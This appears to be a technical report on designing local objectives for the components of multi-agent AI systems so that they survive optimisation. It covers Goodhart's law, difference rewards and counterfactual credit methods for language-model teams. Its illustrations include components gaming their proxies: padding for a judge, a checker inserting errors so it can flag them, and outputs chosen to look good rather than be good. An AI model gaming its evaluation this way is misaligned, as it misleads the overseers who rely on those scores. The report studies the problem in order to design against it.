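# Goodhart-robust local objectives: giving the parts of an AI system goals that survive optimisation

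## Local objectives, global goals and Goodhart's law

A Goodhart-robust local objective is a goal that one part of an AI system can pursue hard without making the whole system worse. Many AI systems now have several parts, such as a model that plans the work, others that search or write, and sometimes one that checks the result. A component is a part that receives inputs, produces outputs and can be optimised separately from the rest. The global objective, G, measures how well the whole system does. A local objective, written g₁, g₂ and so on for each component, is the measure that engineers or a training process use to optimise that component.

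A local objective is nearly always a proxy, a measure that stands in for the actual goal. Optimising a proxy tends to make it a less accurate measure of that goal, a tendency usually called Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart. A system with many components has more ways to go wrong, because each component has its own proxy and can find ways to score well on it while the joint result gets worse.

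### Why components need smaller goals

There are both theoretical and practical reasons to split a task up. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, Demski and Garrabrant argue that dividing a problem into subgoals may be the only efficient way to solve it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a practical example in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025). A lead agent plans the research and starts sub-agents, which search in parallel. Each sub-agent has its own context window (the text a model can process at once) and returns condensed findings. With mid-2025 models, this arrangement beat a single agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research test.

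That figure is weaker evidence for the division of labour than it looks. Multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as an ordinary chat, while single agents used about 4 times as many, and Anthropic found that token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance on a public browsing test. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) compared the two designs at equal cost on interactive benchmarks and found that the added roles contributed nothing. So decomposition does not always help. It is hardest to avoid when the material exceeds what one agent can hold, and the designer then has to decide what each component should aim at.

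One difficulty with the obvious answer, giving every component the global objective, is the amount of computation it takes. *Optimas* (Wu, Sarthi and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for optimising systems of several components, describes how to find the global value of one candidate output. The earlier outputs are held fixed, every component downstream of the candidate is run repeatedly because the outputs vary, and the final scores are averaged. The number of runs grows quickly when this is done for each prompt, setting or weight update under consideration.

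Noise is another problem with training each component on G. If one component does its job well but another fails, G comes out low and training penalises the good work. These errors cancel over many runs, but each update still depends on how the other components happened to perform. Ben-Gal and Tong (2026), in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, measured this effect in pools of small language models that solved school maths problems, with a router picking one answer from the pool. They compared the shared reward with a signal that subtracts an estimate of what the pool would have scored without the agent in question. The alternative had 0.41 times the noise of the shared reward with three agents, 0.15 times with six and 0.09 times with nine. With three agents, they could not separate the two signals by their training results, but with nine,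 agents learned faster from the less noisy signal.

The remaining difficulty would persist even if G could be evaluated exactly and without using any resources. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a house-building agent that starts a sub-agent to build the stairs. If the sub-agent's only objective is stairs, it might use up the timber meant for the roof or block the front door with the staircase. Its goal therefore has to refer to the main goal of building a good house. But if it carries that entire goal, the system now contains a second house-builder, and dividing the task has gained nothing. Subgoals have to be smaller than the goal they serve, which rules out having the helper learn everything its principal values, a remedy people often propose for AI systems in general.

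Once the goal is smaller, the wider system has to judge the component by some limited sign of success. Demski and Garrabrant ask how a designer can get a component to do its job rather than merely persuade the rest of the system that the job is being done. If the house-builder inspects only photographs of the stairs, the component can earn the same reward by building good stairs or by choosing flattering camera angles. Demski and Garrabrant expect the problem to be more tractable for subgoals that a designer sets explicitly than for components found by search. Searching a rich enough space can turn up a component that itself optimises for something else, which they say creates "two chances for misalignment" instead of one.

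### A research assistant with three components

A simple research assistant with three parts is enough to illustrate these problems. When a user asks a question, a retriever searches for passages, a writer turns them into a report, and a checker flags errors in the draft for correction. Real systems have more parts (Anthropic's also has an agent that only places citations). Let G be the share of finished reports that expert graders find correct and properly supported.

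The retriever's local objective is relevance, which a model rates by comparing each passage with the question. This rating doesn't measure whether the passage is true, whether its source has any authority, or whether it repeats other passages. Ten near-copies of one good passage can therefore all score well but give the writer only one piece of evidence. In a similar case, human testers at Anthropic noticed that early versions of the research agents consistently chose content farms, sites written to rank highly in search engines, over academic papers and personal blogs that ranked lower. Adding guidance on source quality to the agents' prompts helped.

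A judge model, a language model instructed to grade, scores the writer. Its score omits whatever it cannot verify from the text in front of it, such as whether the writer left out a passage that contradicted the conclusion, and it can reward fluency instead. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) treats a judge that has come to reward fluent prose as an instance of Goodhart's law and measures the drift by the false-pass rate, which is how often the judge passes work that failed. *Qualixar OS* (2026), which describes software for running teams of agents, raises the same concern about an orchestrator (the agent that hands out the pieces of a task) optimising for a judge's approval, though it infers this from earlier work on reward models. Anthropic, however, found that a single judge call with a fixed rubric agreed well with human graders,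 especially where a question had a clear answer. That agreement makes the judge a reasonable proxy for drafts like the ones it was compared on, but it does not show how the judge will perform on drafts that training has shaped to score highly.

The checker earns a point for each error it flags, regardless of how serious the error is or whether it is real, so it can raise its score by objecting to correct sentences. If the writer deletes whatever the checker flags, the report may lose its most informative claims. The score also depends on how many mistakes the writer makes, so when the writer improves, G rises but an honest checker's score falls.

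Each of these scores would do as a rough indicator for someone monitoring the system, but improving them one at a time would not be enough. Wu and colleagues point out that components that are individually well optimised can still work badly together when the upstream one has no information about which inputs suit the downstream one. For example, a retriever that delivers long technical passages is of little use to a writer that handles only short ones well.

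### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Goodhart stated the law in 1975, in a paper on British monetary policy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes him as saying that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) opens with the broader, popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Goodhart's own wording is more useful to engineers because it identifies a relationship as the thing that fails. Relevance predicted usefulness among passages that nobody had selected for relevance, but selecting for it changes which passages the system sees.

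Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as the collapse of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy under optimisation. They sort these effects into four variants by mechanism.

Regressional Goodhart occurs because selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for its errors. In the simplest model, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise, so a very high score usually reflects both real merit and good luck. If the retriever picks the top passage out of 200, that passage will probably be useful, but less useful than its score suggests. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that this is merely the unavoidable error of an imperfect correlation, whereas Goodhart's law is about things going unexpectedly wrong. The objection has some force because, with well-behaved noise, harder selection still improves the true result on average, just by less than the scores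 suggest. But *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* shows that if very large errors are common enough, proxy and goal can be negatively correlated among the highest scores.

In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes outputs into a range where the relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Among ordinary web pages, those that match the question more closely tend to be more useful, but the closest match of all may repeat the question in every paragraph and never answer it. The error is systematic in this range, and selecting harder for a close match makes the chosen passage worse in absolute terms.

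Causal Goodhart occurs when a proxy correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it, so acting on the proxy doesn't advance the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives an example that applies directly to the writer. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers run long. A judge that has learned this pattern will favour length, and a writer optimised against the judge will pad. This doesn't require extreme outputs, since padding a two-page report to three pages already raises the score without adding information.

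In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with its own goals exploits the proxy. For the retriever, these agents are publishers who tune their pages to search rankings. An incentive can also create the adversary. Manheim and Garrabrant recall the story, possibly apocryphal, of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. A checker with permission to edit the draft could similarly insert errors and then flag them, which is one of several ways a component can influence its own evaluation.

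Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the variants tend to appear in order as optimisation increases, with regressional first, then causal, extremal and finally adversarial. If so, a proxy can pass every test under light optimisation and then fail under heavier optimisation in a way the tests did not reveal. But this order is only rough. Content farms misled Anthropic's early agents even though the agents were not optimising heavily, because the publishers had already done the optimising.

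### Robustness as a matter of degree

A local objective is Goodhart-robust if a component can raise it using a stated amount of optimisation without lowering the global objective. The amount has to be stated because every proxy fails somewhere. This amount, called optimisation pressure, is how strongly the process selects outputs for a high score. A convenient measure is the number of candidates from which the system takes the best.

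Suppose the writer produces several drafts and the system keeps the one the judge rates highest.

| Drafts per report | Reports correct and supported (G) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 8 | 68% |
| 64 | 62% |
| 512 | 51% |

Selecting by the judge's score still beats taking a single unselected draft when there are 64 drafts to choose from, but stops doing so somewhere before 512. A developer who had tested only up to 8 would have seen only improvement. By 64 the system has lost most of what it had gained at 8, so a stricter developer would want to stop earlier. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that for general-purpose AI nobody can locate this point in advance, because it depends on rare, large errors in the proxy that developers cannot observe beforehand. In a narrow system where developers can measure G, they can find the point by testing, but the result covers only the optimisation pressure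 they tested.

It also covers only the optimiser they tested. A weak writer's 64 drafts are all attempts at a good report, but a more capable writer might include a few that exploit a known weakness of the judge. Gao and colleagues warn that their models were not powerful enough to manipulate the proxy, and that the regularities they measured may break down for models that are. Demski and Garrabrant's related requirement, robustness to relative scale, is that a design should not depend on its subsystems being similarly powerful. In particular, it should not rely on the judge outsmarting the writer unless there is a strong reason why the judge always will.

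Whether a local objective agrees with G also depends on the other components. A relevance score that is safe when the writer ignores poor passages may be harmful when the writer quotes everything it receives. Wu and colleagues describe how updating one component affects those on either side of it. The same output from an upstream component can lead to a different global result, and the functions that score downstream components' work start to receive inputs unlike those they were trained on. Anthropic also reports that small changes to its lead agent could unpredictably alter the sub-agents' behaviour. A formal test of agreement with G therefore needs to include a description of what the other components are doing, and it needs to be repeated after they change.

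### The gap between parts and whole, and the gap between the whole and people

G, which we have so far treated as the true goal, can itself differ from what people want. In the research assistant, G is a verdict by expert graders, who may favour confident reports or overlook that the user asked the wrong question. A system with local objectives therefore has two separate gaps where optimisation can go wrong. One is between each g and G, which designs for local objectives aim to address, and the other is between G and what people want.

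The gap between G and what people want exists even in a system with a single component. *Robust Delegation*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, attributes the gap to an agent's inability to write out exactly what it wants, which means it can hardly guarantee that a successor will help it get there. Training on human preferences does not remove the difficulty. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), such training makes a learned reward model the target, so the agent maximises a model of human judgement rather than the judgement itself.

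Gao and colleagues found that as optimisation against a proxy reward model continued, the proxy score kept rising while the "true" score peaked and then fell. But the "true" score came from another fixed reward model, which stood in for human labels, a limitation that *The Veto Variable* also notes. The experiment therefore compared one measure with another, which makes it evidence about the gap between a local objective and G. It bears only by analogy on the gap between G and what people want, although the two gaps are easy to confuse.

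Better local objectives can narrow only the gap between g and G. If G rewards the wrong thing, components that follow it faithfully will produce the wrong thing more efficiently. The two gaps also need different checks. Developers who suspect a local objective can run the whole system and compare the local score with G, but there is no further score to compare G with, so people have to look at the results. For example, a better local objective for the search agents might have kept the content farms out, but Anthropic cites the bias towards them as an example of what automated evaluations miss and human testers catch.

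## When a local objective agrees with the global goal

To narrow the gap between a local objective and G, designers need to define agreement. The weakest of the obvious definitions is correlation, where higher local scores go with higher values of G across the outputs a component typically produces. A stricter definition requires the same output to be best under both the local objective and G. The strictest requires both to rank every pair of outputs in the same order while the other components stay fixed.

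### From correlation to a full ranking

Suppose the writer in the research assistant produces six drafts for one question. The judge's score is the writer's local objective, and G is the chance that expert graders would accept the finished report.

| Draft | Judge's score | Chance of acceptance (G) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10% |
| B | 15 | 20% |
| C | 20 | 15% |
| D | 80 | 85% |
| E | 85 | 90% |
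| F | 90 | 40% |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.83, because the judge separates A, B and C from the rest. But a system that keeps the highest-scoring draft publishes F, which has a 40% chance of acceptance, slightly below the 43% average from picking a draft at random. A high correlation across all six drafts doesn't ensure that the top-scoring one is a good choice.

If engineers repaired the judge so that F scored 70, the judge and the graders would agree that E is the best draft. This helps only if the writer can produce something like E. If the writer could manage only drafts like A, B and C on a harder question, the judge would still score C above B, even though B is better. Training has the same problem because it improves a component in small steps from wherever it starts and may never reach the best output.

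If a judge ranked every pair of drafts correctly, choosing the higher-scoring draft could never lower G. This would hold for any number of candidates, so the judge's score would be Goodhart-robust at any optimisation pressure as long as the other components stayed the same. The scores would not have to equal G. For example, half of G or G plus 100 would also work. More complex transformations are risky when results vary by chance, because they can change which of two options has the higher average.

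### The factored condition

David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, then at NASA's Ames Research Center, built a theory around this strictest kind of agreement. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999), they consider large systems with little or no central control, in which every part learns from its own rewards. A single learner could not run such a system because it would have too many possible policies to search. Many learners might manage it, but the designer then has to turn the measure of the whole system's performance into a reward for each part. Each part must be able to improve its own reward in practice, and doing so must improve the whole.

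Wolpert and Tumer compare this designer with a regulator who uses antitrust law to steer companies. The regulator has to work with the desires people already have, but the designer of an artificial system chooses each part's reward and so doesn't need auctions or other devices to get honest answers. This applies less well to language models, because they bring habits from their earlier training.

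To state the condition, write z for the choices of all components together, zᵢ for the choice of component i, and z₋ᵢ for the choices of all the others. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, call a system factored if the following holds for every component i and any two joint choices z and z′ that differ only in what i does:

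gᵢ(z) ≥ gᵢ(z′) if and only if G(z) ≥ G(z′)

A factored objective must do more than avoid harming G. A local objective that always equals 5 can never lead a component to lower G, since no change raises it, but it isn't factored because it stays the same when G changes. The alignment property that Optimas learns from data is closely related to factoredness.

The definition deliberately leaves out how a component's choice affects the other components' rewards, and what happens when several components change at once. Wolpert and colleagues considered the more natural-sounding rule that any change that raises every component's reward must also raise G. Any set of local objectives that add up to G satisfies this rule, but in their experiments, described below, one such system settles into a very poor state.

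Even a factored system can perform badly. Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, separate the possible reasons with a quantity they call intelligence. A component's intelligence on some measure is the share of its possible choices that score no higher than the one it made, given what the others did. A value of 1 means that it could not have done better alone. Let N_g list the components' intelligences on their local objectives, N_G their intelligences on G, and let s stand for the design, including the local objectives. Then

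P(G | s) = ∫ dN_G P(G | N_G, s) ∫ dN_g P(N_G | N_g, s) P(N_g | s)

The last term, P(N_g | s), describes how well the components do on their own objectives. The middle term, P(N_G | N_g, s), describes how far that success carries over to G. In a factored design it carries over completely, because N_g and N_G are identical. The first term, P(G | N_G, s), describes how high G is once every component does well on G. A factored design therefore doesn't guarantee that the components can learn or that they coordinate.

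### Why G itself is a poor teacher

The simplest factored design, which Tumer and Wolpert call a team game, gives every component G as its reward. Its weakness is low learnability, because the other components add noise to each component's reward. Wolpert and colleagues define learnability as how strongly a component's reward responds to its own choices, divided by how strongly it responds to the other components' choices. If G is the sum of independent contributions of equal size from 100 components, each component accounts for 1% of the variance in G and has a learnability of 1/√99, or about 0.1.

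Tumer and Wolpert use a version of learnability closer to how learning algorithms operate. They take the difference in average reward between two choices and divide it by the noise around those averages. They show that if one reward has higher learnability than another for every pair of choices, a suitably scaled version of the more learnable reward leads to better choices on average. They also report that, in general, a system cannot both be factored and have unlimited learnability for all its components. The aim is therefore to remove as much noise from G as possible without changing its ranking.

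### Difference rewards

A difference reward removes noise by subtracting a term that does not depend on the component's own choice:

gᵢ(z) = G(z) − D(z₋ᵢ)

Every such reward is factored. If z and z′ differ only in component i's choice, D has the same value in both, so gᵢ(z) − gᵢ(z′) = G(z) − G(z′).

Any D will do for the proof, but a good D tracks the part of G that the other components cause, so that subtraction cancels it. The theory offers two main candidates. The wonderful life utility, named after the Frank Capra film, replaces the component's choice with a fixed default, cᵢ:

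WLUᵢ(z) = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ, cᵢ)

The aristocrat utility subtracts the average of G over the choices the component might have made, weighted by some distribution f:

AUᵢ(z) = G(z) − E_f[G | z₋ᵢ]

Tumer and Wolpert show that, under mild approximations, using this average as D maximises learnability. The wonderful life utility is usually less learnable but easier to compute, since it needs only one alternative value of G.

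Suppose the research assistant's retriever ran a broad search, the writer produced a long report and the checker deleted every sentence it had flagged. This combination gives an average G of 60. The table shows what G would average if one component had done something else while the other two followed their usual policies. The aristocrat column treats each component's three options as equally likely.

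| Component | Default | Alternative | Actual choice | Wonderful life | Aristocrat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | Return nothing: 24 | Narrow search: 48 | Broad search: 60 | 60 − 24 = 36 | 60 − 44 = 16 |
| Writer | Paste the passages: 36 | Short report: 66 | Long report: 60 | 60 − 36 = 24 | 60 − 54 = 6 |
| Checker | No edits: 63 | Fix serious errors: 72 | Delete all flagged: 60 | 60 − 63 = −3 | 60 − 65 = −5 |

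The checker's reward is negative because its deletions made the system do worse. Under its old objective of one point per flagged error, the same behaviour would have earned it a high score. If it switched to fixing only serious errors, G would rise by 12, and so would its wonderful life utility (from −3 to 9) and its aristocrat utility (from −5 to 7). The three wonderful life rewards add up to 57 rather than 60, which is fine because the factored condition does not require local objectives to sum to G.

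The gain in learnability shows up when conditions change. If the question were easier and every figure in the table were 20 points higher, a component rewarded with G would receive 80 instead of 60 for the same behaviour, while the difference rewards would not change.

The proof requires D to be independent of the component's choice, which takes some care to ensure in a pipeline. The writer reads what the retriever returns, so a different search leads to a different draft. If D contained the draft from the actual run, it would depend on the retriever's choice and would no longer cancel. Wolpert and colleagues avoid this by replacing everything the component influences, which they call its effect set, with fixed values. The system may never be able to produce the resulting combination, but nobody has to work out how it would have run without the component.

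This approach suits systems where G is a formula. But in a chain of language models, it would blank out everything after the retriever and leave the graders with no report to assess. The alternative, used in the table, is to put in the default and rerun the later components under their usual policies. D then depends on the question and those policies but not on what the retriever did, so the proof still holds for averages.

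### The bar problem

The best-known test of these rewards is a version of the El Farol bar problem, which the economist W. Brian Arthur introduced in 1994. In Wolpert and colleagues' version, 168 agents each choose one of seven nights to visit a bar each week. A night with y visitors produces a reward of y·exp(−y/6), which is highest at six visitors because people dislike a bar that is empty or packed. G is the sum of the seven nights' rewards. Each agent estimates each night's value from the rewards it has received on that night, then chooses at random with a bias towards nights with higher estimates. This bias grows over time.

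When there are four times as many agents as the bar can comfortably hold, the best arrangement sends six agents on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh. The seventh night is then worthless, but the arrangement yields about 13.2 in total. An even spread puts 24 agents in the bar every night and yields about 3.1.

Wolpert and colleagues compared three rewards, using the same learning settings for each and averaging over 50 runs. Under uniform division, the agents present on a night share that night's reward equally. Under the team game, every agent receives G. Under the wonderful life utility, an agent receives G minus what G would have been if that agent had stayed away.

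| Reward | World reward in a typical run at week 2,000 | Weeks to converge |
|---|---|---|
| Wonderful life | 13.05 | under about 220 |
| Team game (G) | 6.01 | 6,500 |
| Uniform division | 3.25 | does not reach the optimum |

Uniform division fails even though the agents' rewards add up to G. An agent in the crowd of 132 can raise its share from almost nothing to 0.31 by moving to a night with six visitors, so it moves, and others follow until every night is overcrowded. The first agent's move also lowers that night's total from 2.21 to 2.18, and this loss falls mainly on the people already there. Under the wonderful life utility, the mover would bear the whole loss. Its reward would fall from roughly zero to −0.03, so it stays where it is.

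The team game is factored and eventually reached the optimum, but it took more than 30 times as long as the wonderful life utility. In a second setup, where only one night counted towards G, the team game needed 1,250 weeks, five times as long. Wolpert and colleagues put the difference in learnability at a factor of about 11. When they varied the number of agents in the one-night setup, the team game worked well in small groups and got worse as the groups grew, while the wonderful life utility's performance hardly changed. The wonderful life utility also needed less information, because an agent only had to know the attendance on its own night.

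These results show clearly that it is not enough for local rewards to add up to G, and that noise matters. But the problem suits difference rewards unusually well, because the agents affect one another only through attendance, and computing G without a given agent only requires subtracting one from the attendance count.

The choice of D can also matter more than it did here. Tumer and Wolpert tested a problem in which each agent decides whether to include one faulty measuring device in a group, and the goal is for the errors to cancel. With 100 agents and 1,000 runs, the agents rewarded with G struggled to learn and those with the aristocrat utility did best. As the number of devices grew to 1,000, only the agents with the aristocrat utility improved faster than random choice did, even though the wonderful life utility is just as factored.

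### Where the guarantee stops

When every component of a factored system does as well as it can given the others, no change to one component alone improves G, but changing several together might. The smallest example has two components with two options each, such as two formats for passing citations from the retriever to the writer.

| | Writer uses a | Writer uses b |
|---|---|---|
| Retriever uses a | 2 | 0 |
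| Retriever uses b | 0 | 3 |

At (a, a) the system scores 2. If either component switches alone, G falls to 0, and any reward that ranks choices as G does falls too. Each component is therefore making its best choice given the other's, but even with perfectly aligned objectives the system scores less than the 3 it could have at (b, b).

Random exploration is unlikely to help. If each component tries b 5% of the time, both try it together once in 400 attempts. For the retriever, b then yields an average of 0.15 and a yields 1.9. Option b is better for either component only when the other uses it more than 40% of the time, so learning pushes both back towards a.

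The same table shows a problem with simultaneous changes. Suppose the retriever uses a and the writer uses b, which scores 0. Switching either one alone would raise the score, but if both switch in the same update, the retriever uses b and the writer uses a, which also scores 0. The factored condition covers one change at a time, so a training process that updates all components at once can lose the improvement that each update would have brought alone.

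The remedy is to search over joint changes and judge them by G, but this takes a lot of computation because each added component multiplies the number of combinations. In *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari combined the two approaches by having learning agents propose a joint change, which a separate step accepts or rejects mostly according to G. They tried this on a packing problem in which 20 agents each place one item and the goal is to use few bins.

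With the wonderful life utility, the combined method used 3.32 bins on average, compared with 3.52 for the same agents without the acceptance step, a difference within the margin of error. With the team game, the average was 7.84 bins with or without the step, which is worse than the 6.00 of simulated annealing, a standard search method with no learning agents. In this problem, a learnable reward made far more difference than the acceptance step did.

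### Counterfactual credit in teams of language models

In the bar problem, we can calculate what would have happened without an agent in one line of arithmetic. In a team of language models, we have to either estimate it or rerun part of the system, and the methods differ mainly in which they do.

*Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017) introduced an influential method called COMA. A critic, a model trained to predict the team's future reward, scores the agents' joint action. For each agent, COMA subtracts from this score the average predicted score over all the actions that agent could have taken, with the other agents' actions held fixed. This amounts to an aristocrat utility that uses a learned estimate of G. Subtracting this average reduces noise without biasing the direction of learning because, as *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*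 (2024) explains, the average does not depend on the agent's own action.

In a test on controlling units in the video game StarCraft, COMA trained faster and performed better than other methods of its type. But COMA averages over a short list of possible actions, and a language model's action is a whole message, so there are too many possible actions to list.

Several recent methods instead remove a component's message and see what changes. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) does this for pairs of models in which one thinks and the other solves, to prevent the free-riding that a shared reward can encourage. The method often improved mathematical reasoning, but the gains varied across models and datasets.

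*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) applies the idea to a planner that hands subtasks to workers who search the web and run code. Its method, SHARP, is named after the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that divides a joint payoff by averaging each participant's contribution over every possible subset of the others. With ten workers, the exact calculation would require evaluating 1,024 subsets. SHARP approximates the rule with one comparison per worker. It scores the final answer for correctness, then subtracts the score the answer would get with that worker's output masked. This is a wonderful life utility in which the default is no output.

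The approximation differs from the Shapley value when workers duplicate each other. If two workers find the same decisive fact, removing either one changes nothing, so the approximation gives both zero, while the Shapley value gives each half the credit. Zero is still the right signal for deciding whether one of them should do something else while the other carries on, but it is a poor measure of what the two are worth together.

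In SHARP, a worker's reward is 0.9 times the team's result G, plus 0.9 times this credit, plus 0.1 times a score for valid tool calls. If G₋ᵢ is the result with worker i masked, the first two parts come to 1.8 × (G − ½G₋ᵢ), which is still a difference reward, though it removes less noise than the credit alone. The tool score is not a difference reward, and its small weight limits its influence less than it seems to, because SHARP divides rewards by their spread across eight attempts at the same question. When all eight attempts have the same result and the same credit, the worker can learn only from differences in the tool score, and the division magnifies them.

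Masking also departs from the theory by leaving the other agents' earlier interactions in place. If the planner has already passed one worker's finding to another, the finding remains after the first worker is masked, and that worker gets too little credit. The planner's own credit is an average of its workers' positive credits rather than a counterfactual, so the proof does not cover it.

SHARP averaged 32.56 across four question-answering benchmarks, compared with 30.81 for the strongest multi-agent method without individual credit. Its largest gain was on MuSiQue, which requires combining several facts, where it scored 50.76 against 47.00. That test set had only 200 questions, so the standard error of each score is about 3.5 points. The share of sub-agent calls with negative credit fell from 5.48% to 4.40%, and the share with positive credit rose from 11.03% to 12.96%. The remaining calls,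 more than 80%, made no difference to whether the answer was correct. The extra evaluations roughly doubled training time, from about 684 to 1,345 seconds per batch, although the trained system used about 9% fewer tokens per question.

One of SHARP's case studies shows how this kind of credit carries over faults in G. A worker was asked which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781, and reported that Thomas Jefferson was governor and that no formal parties existed yet. When that report was masked, the planner answered "Democratic-Republican". The case study classes the worker as harmful, which under SHARP's scoring means that "Democratic-Republican" counted as correct and the historically accurate answer did not.

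Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, criticise removal on different grounds. Deleting a message gives the later agents an input unlike anything they normally see, so the comparison measures the value of the agent's presence rather than the value of what it wrote. They prove that this shifts the credit of every alternative message at that point by the same amount, and that more runs do not reduce the shift. The alternatives therefore keep their order, as the theory predicts for any choice of default. But the shift differs between agents, so it can distort comparisons between them. It can also distort labels such as "harmful" that depend on whether a credit is positive or negative.

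Their own method, C3, replaces a message instead of deleting it. It goes back to a point in a recorded run, samples several messages the agent might have written there, and lets the rest of the team continue from each one to a final result. Each message's credit is its average result minus the average for the other sampled messages. This is a sampled version of the aristocrat utility. The credit is unbiased if the record contains everything that affects what happens next, or if the re-run draws any random part afresh. The record must include tool results, stored memories and decisions about which agent acts next. If an agent has changed an outside system that a re-run cannot restore, the credit is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased.

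Chen and colleagues checked the credits against a separate reference that used 16 continuations for each message. On a two-agent team solving maths problems, C3 with four continuations had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the reference. Two such references had a correlation of 0.73 with each other, so there was little room for improvement. A critic trained on the same runs had a correlation of only 0.29 with the reference, which is a reason for caution about methods that estimate counterfactuals instead of running them.

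The training results are harder to interpret. With answers limited to 512 tokens, the team trained with C3 solved 82.8% of the problems in MATH500, a standard set of competition problems. A method that gives every message in a run the same score reached 74.5%, and one with a learned critic reached 69.3%. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the untrained team already solved 88.5%. Training with C3 raised this to 89.5%, and training with the critic raised it to 88.9%. Much of the larger gain at 512 tokens may therefore come from learning to fit solutions within the limit.

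At the longer limit, C3 still used fewer tokens in training, with 120.0 million compared with 191.9 million for the critic-based method and 213.6 million for the shared score. All three methods ran each problem to the end eight times, but C3 reuses the start of a run and regenerates only what follows the changed message. The two-agent team therefore writes 10 messages per problem instead of 16.

The saving does not solve the noise problem in longer chains. Chen and colleagues split the continuations into two halves and measured how consistently C3 ranked alternative first messages between the halves. For every team, they used four alternatives with four continuations each.

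| Team | Agreement between halves | Variance in true value of the messages | Noise variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-agent chain | 0.64 | 0.077 | 0.023 |
| 3-agent chain | 0.16 | 0.014 | 0.038 |
| 5-agent chain | 0.15 | 0.011 | 0.041 |
| 10-agent chain | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.049 |

The noise roughly doubles between the shortest and longest chains, but the more important change is that the first message matters less. In the ten-agent chain, the first agent only restates the problem, and its choice of words has almost no effect on the answer. Agreement between halves should be about S/(S + 2N), where S is the variance in true value and N is the noise variance, and the measurements fit this closely. Noise variance is inversely proportional to the number of continuations, so matching the two-agent chain's agreement in the ten-agent chain would take roughly 200 continuations per message instead of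 four. Running that many would rarely be worthwhile for a message with so little influence, but the number needed for exact credit grows quickly as effects get smaller.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) found that C3 was the only method among 84 selected works that explicitly estimates what individual messages contributed. C3 was tested on chains of at most ten decision points, whereas Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, reports systems with up to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 coordinated steps.

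## How the agreement breaks as optimisation gets stronger

An exact difference reward ranks a component's choices in the same order as G, but computing it can take too many runs to be practical. Developers usually optimise components for approximations that are easier to compute but contain errors. The harm depends on how large the errors can get, what the approximation leaves out, and how well the rest of the system handles a component whose outputs have become unusual.

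### Picking the best of many candidates

Suppose each passage a retriever could return has a true value, its contribution to G, and the local score equals this value plus an error. Value and error are independent, and each is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The retriever scores 100 passages and returns the one with the highest score.

The scores have a variance of 2, so their standard deviation is 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the top passage scores about 3.55. Because value and error have the same spread, each accounts on average for half of that score. The top passage's true value is therefore about 1.77, whereas selecting by an error-free score would have yielded a passage worth 2.51.

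Now suppose the system has three stages whose true values add up, and each stage picks the highest-scoring of 100 options. The three scores sum to 10.64 and the three true values to 5.32. Selection favours positive errors at every stage, so the errors add up rather than cancel. The average shortfall triples, from 1.77 for one stage to 5.32 for three, while its standard deviation grows only from about 0.77 to 1.33. Adding stages therefore makes it more certain that the sum of local scores will overstate the total true value.

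Selecting at each stage still works well here. If the system instead ran the whole pipeline 100 times and kept the run with the highest total score, the true total would be only 3.07, because a run with an excellent passage often has a mediocre draft.

These results depend on the errors rarely being very large. Extreme values are much more common in a heavy-tailed distribution than in a normal one. If the errors instead follow a heavy-tailed distribution (Student's t with three degrees of freedom, rescaled to the same standard deviation as before), the correlation between score and value is still 0.71, but selection has a very different effect.

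| Candidates | True value of winner, normal errors | True value of winner, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 0.3 |

With heavy-tailed errors, the winner's true value peaks at about 1.3 with a few dozen candidates, then falls towards 0, the average for a random passage. With 10,000 candidates, the winner's average score is above 17, nearly all of it error. A developer who checked only the correlation on ordinary outputs could not tell the two cases apart.

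### Weak, strong and benign Goodhart

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove general results of this kind. They write the measure as the goal plus a discrepancy (g = G + ξ in this report's notation). They represent optimisation by keeping only the top fraction α of candidates by measure and letting α shrink towards zero. They call the effect weak if the correlation between measure and goal among the remaining candidates approaches zero, and strong if it becomes negative.

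The strong effect appears when the goal has an upper limit and the discrepancy follows a power law, meaning that the probability of a discrepancy larger than x falls only as a power of x. To pass a high threshold, a poor candidate needs a larger discrepancy than a good one. Under a power law, the average size of discrepancies above a given minimum is proportional to that minimum. A poor candidate that passes therefore tends to overshoot the threshold by more than a good one, and the highest scores go to worse candidates.

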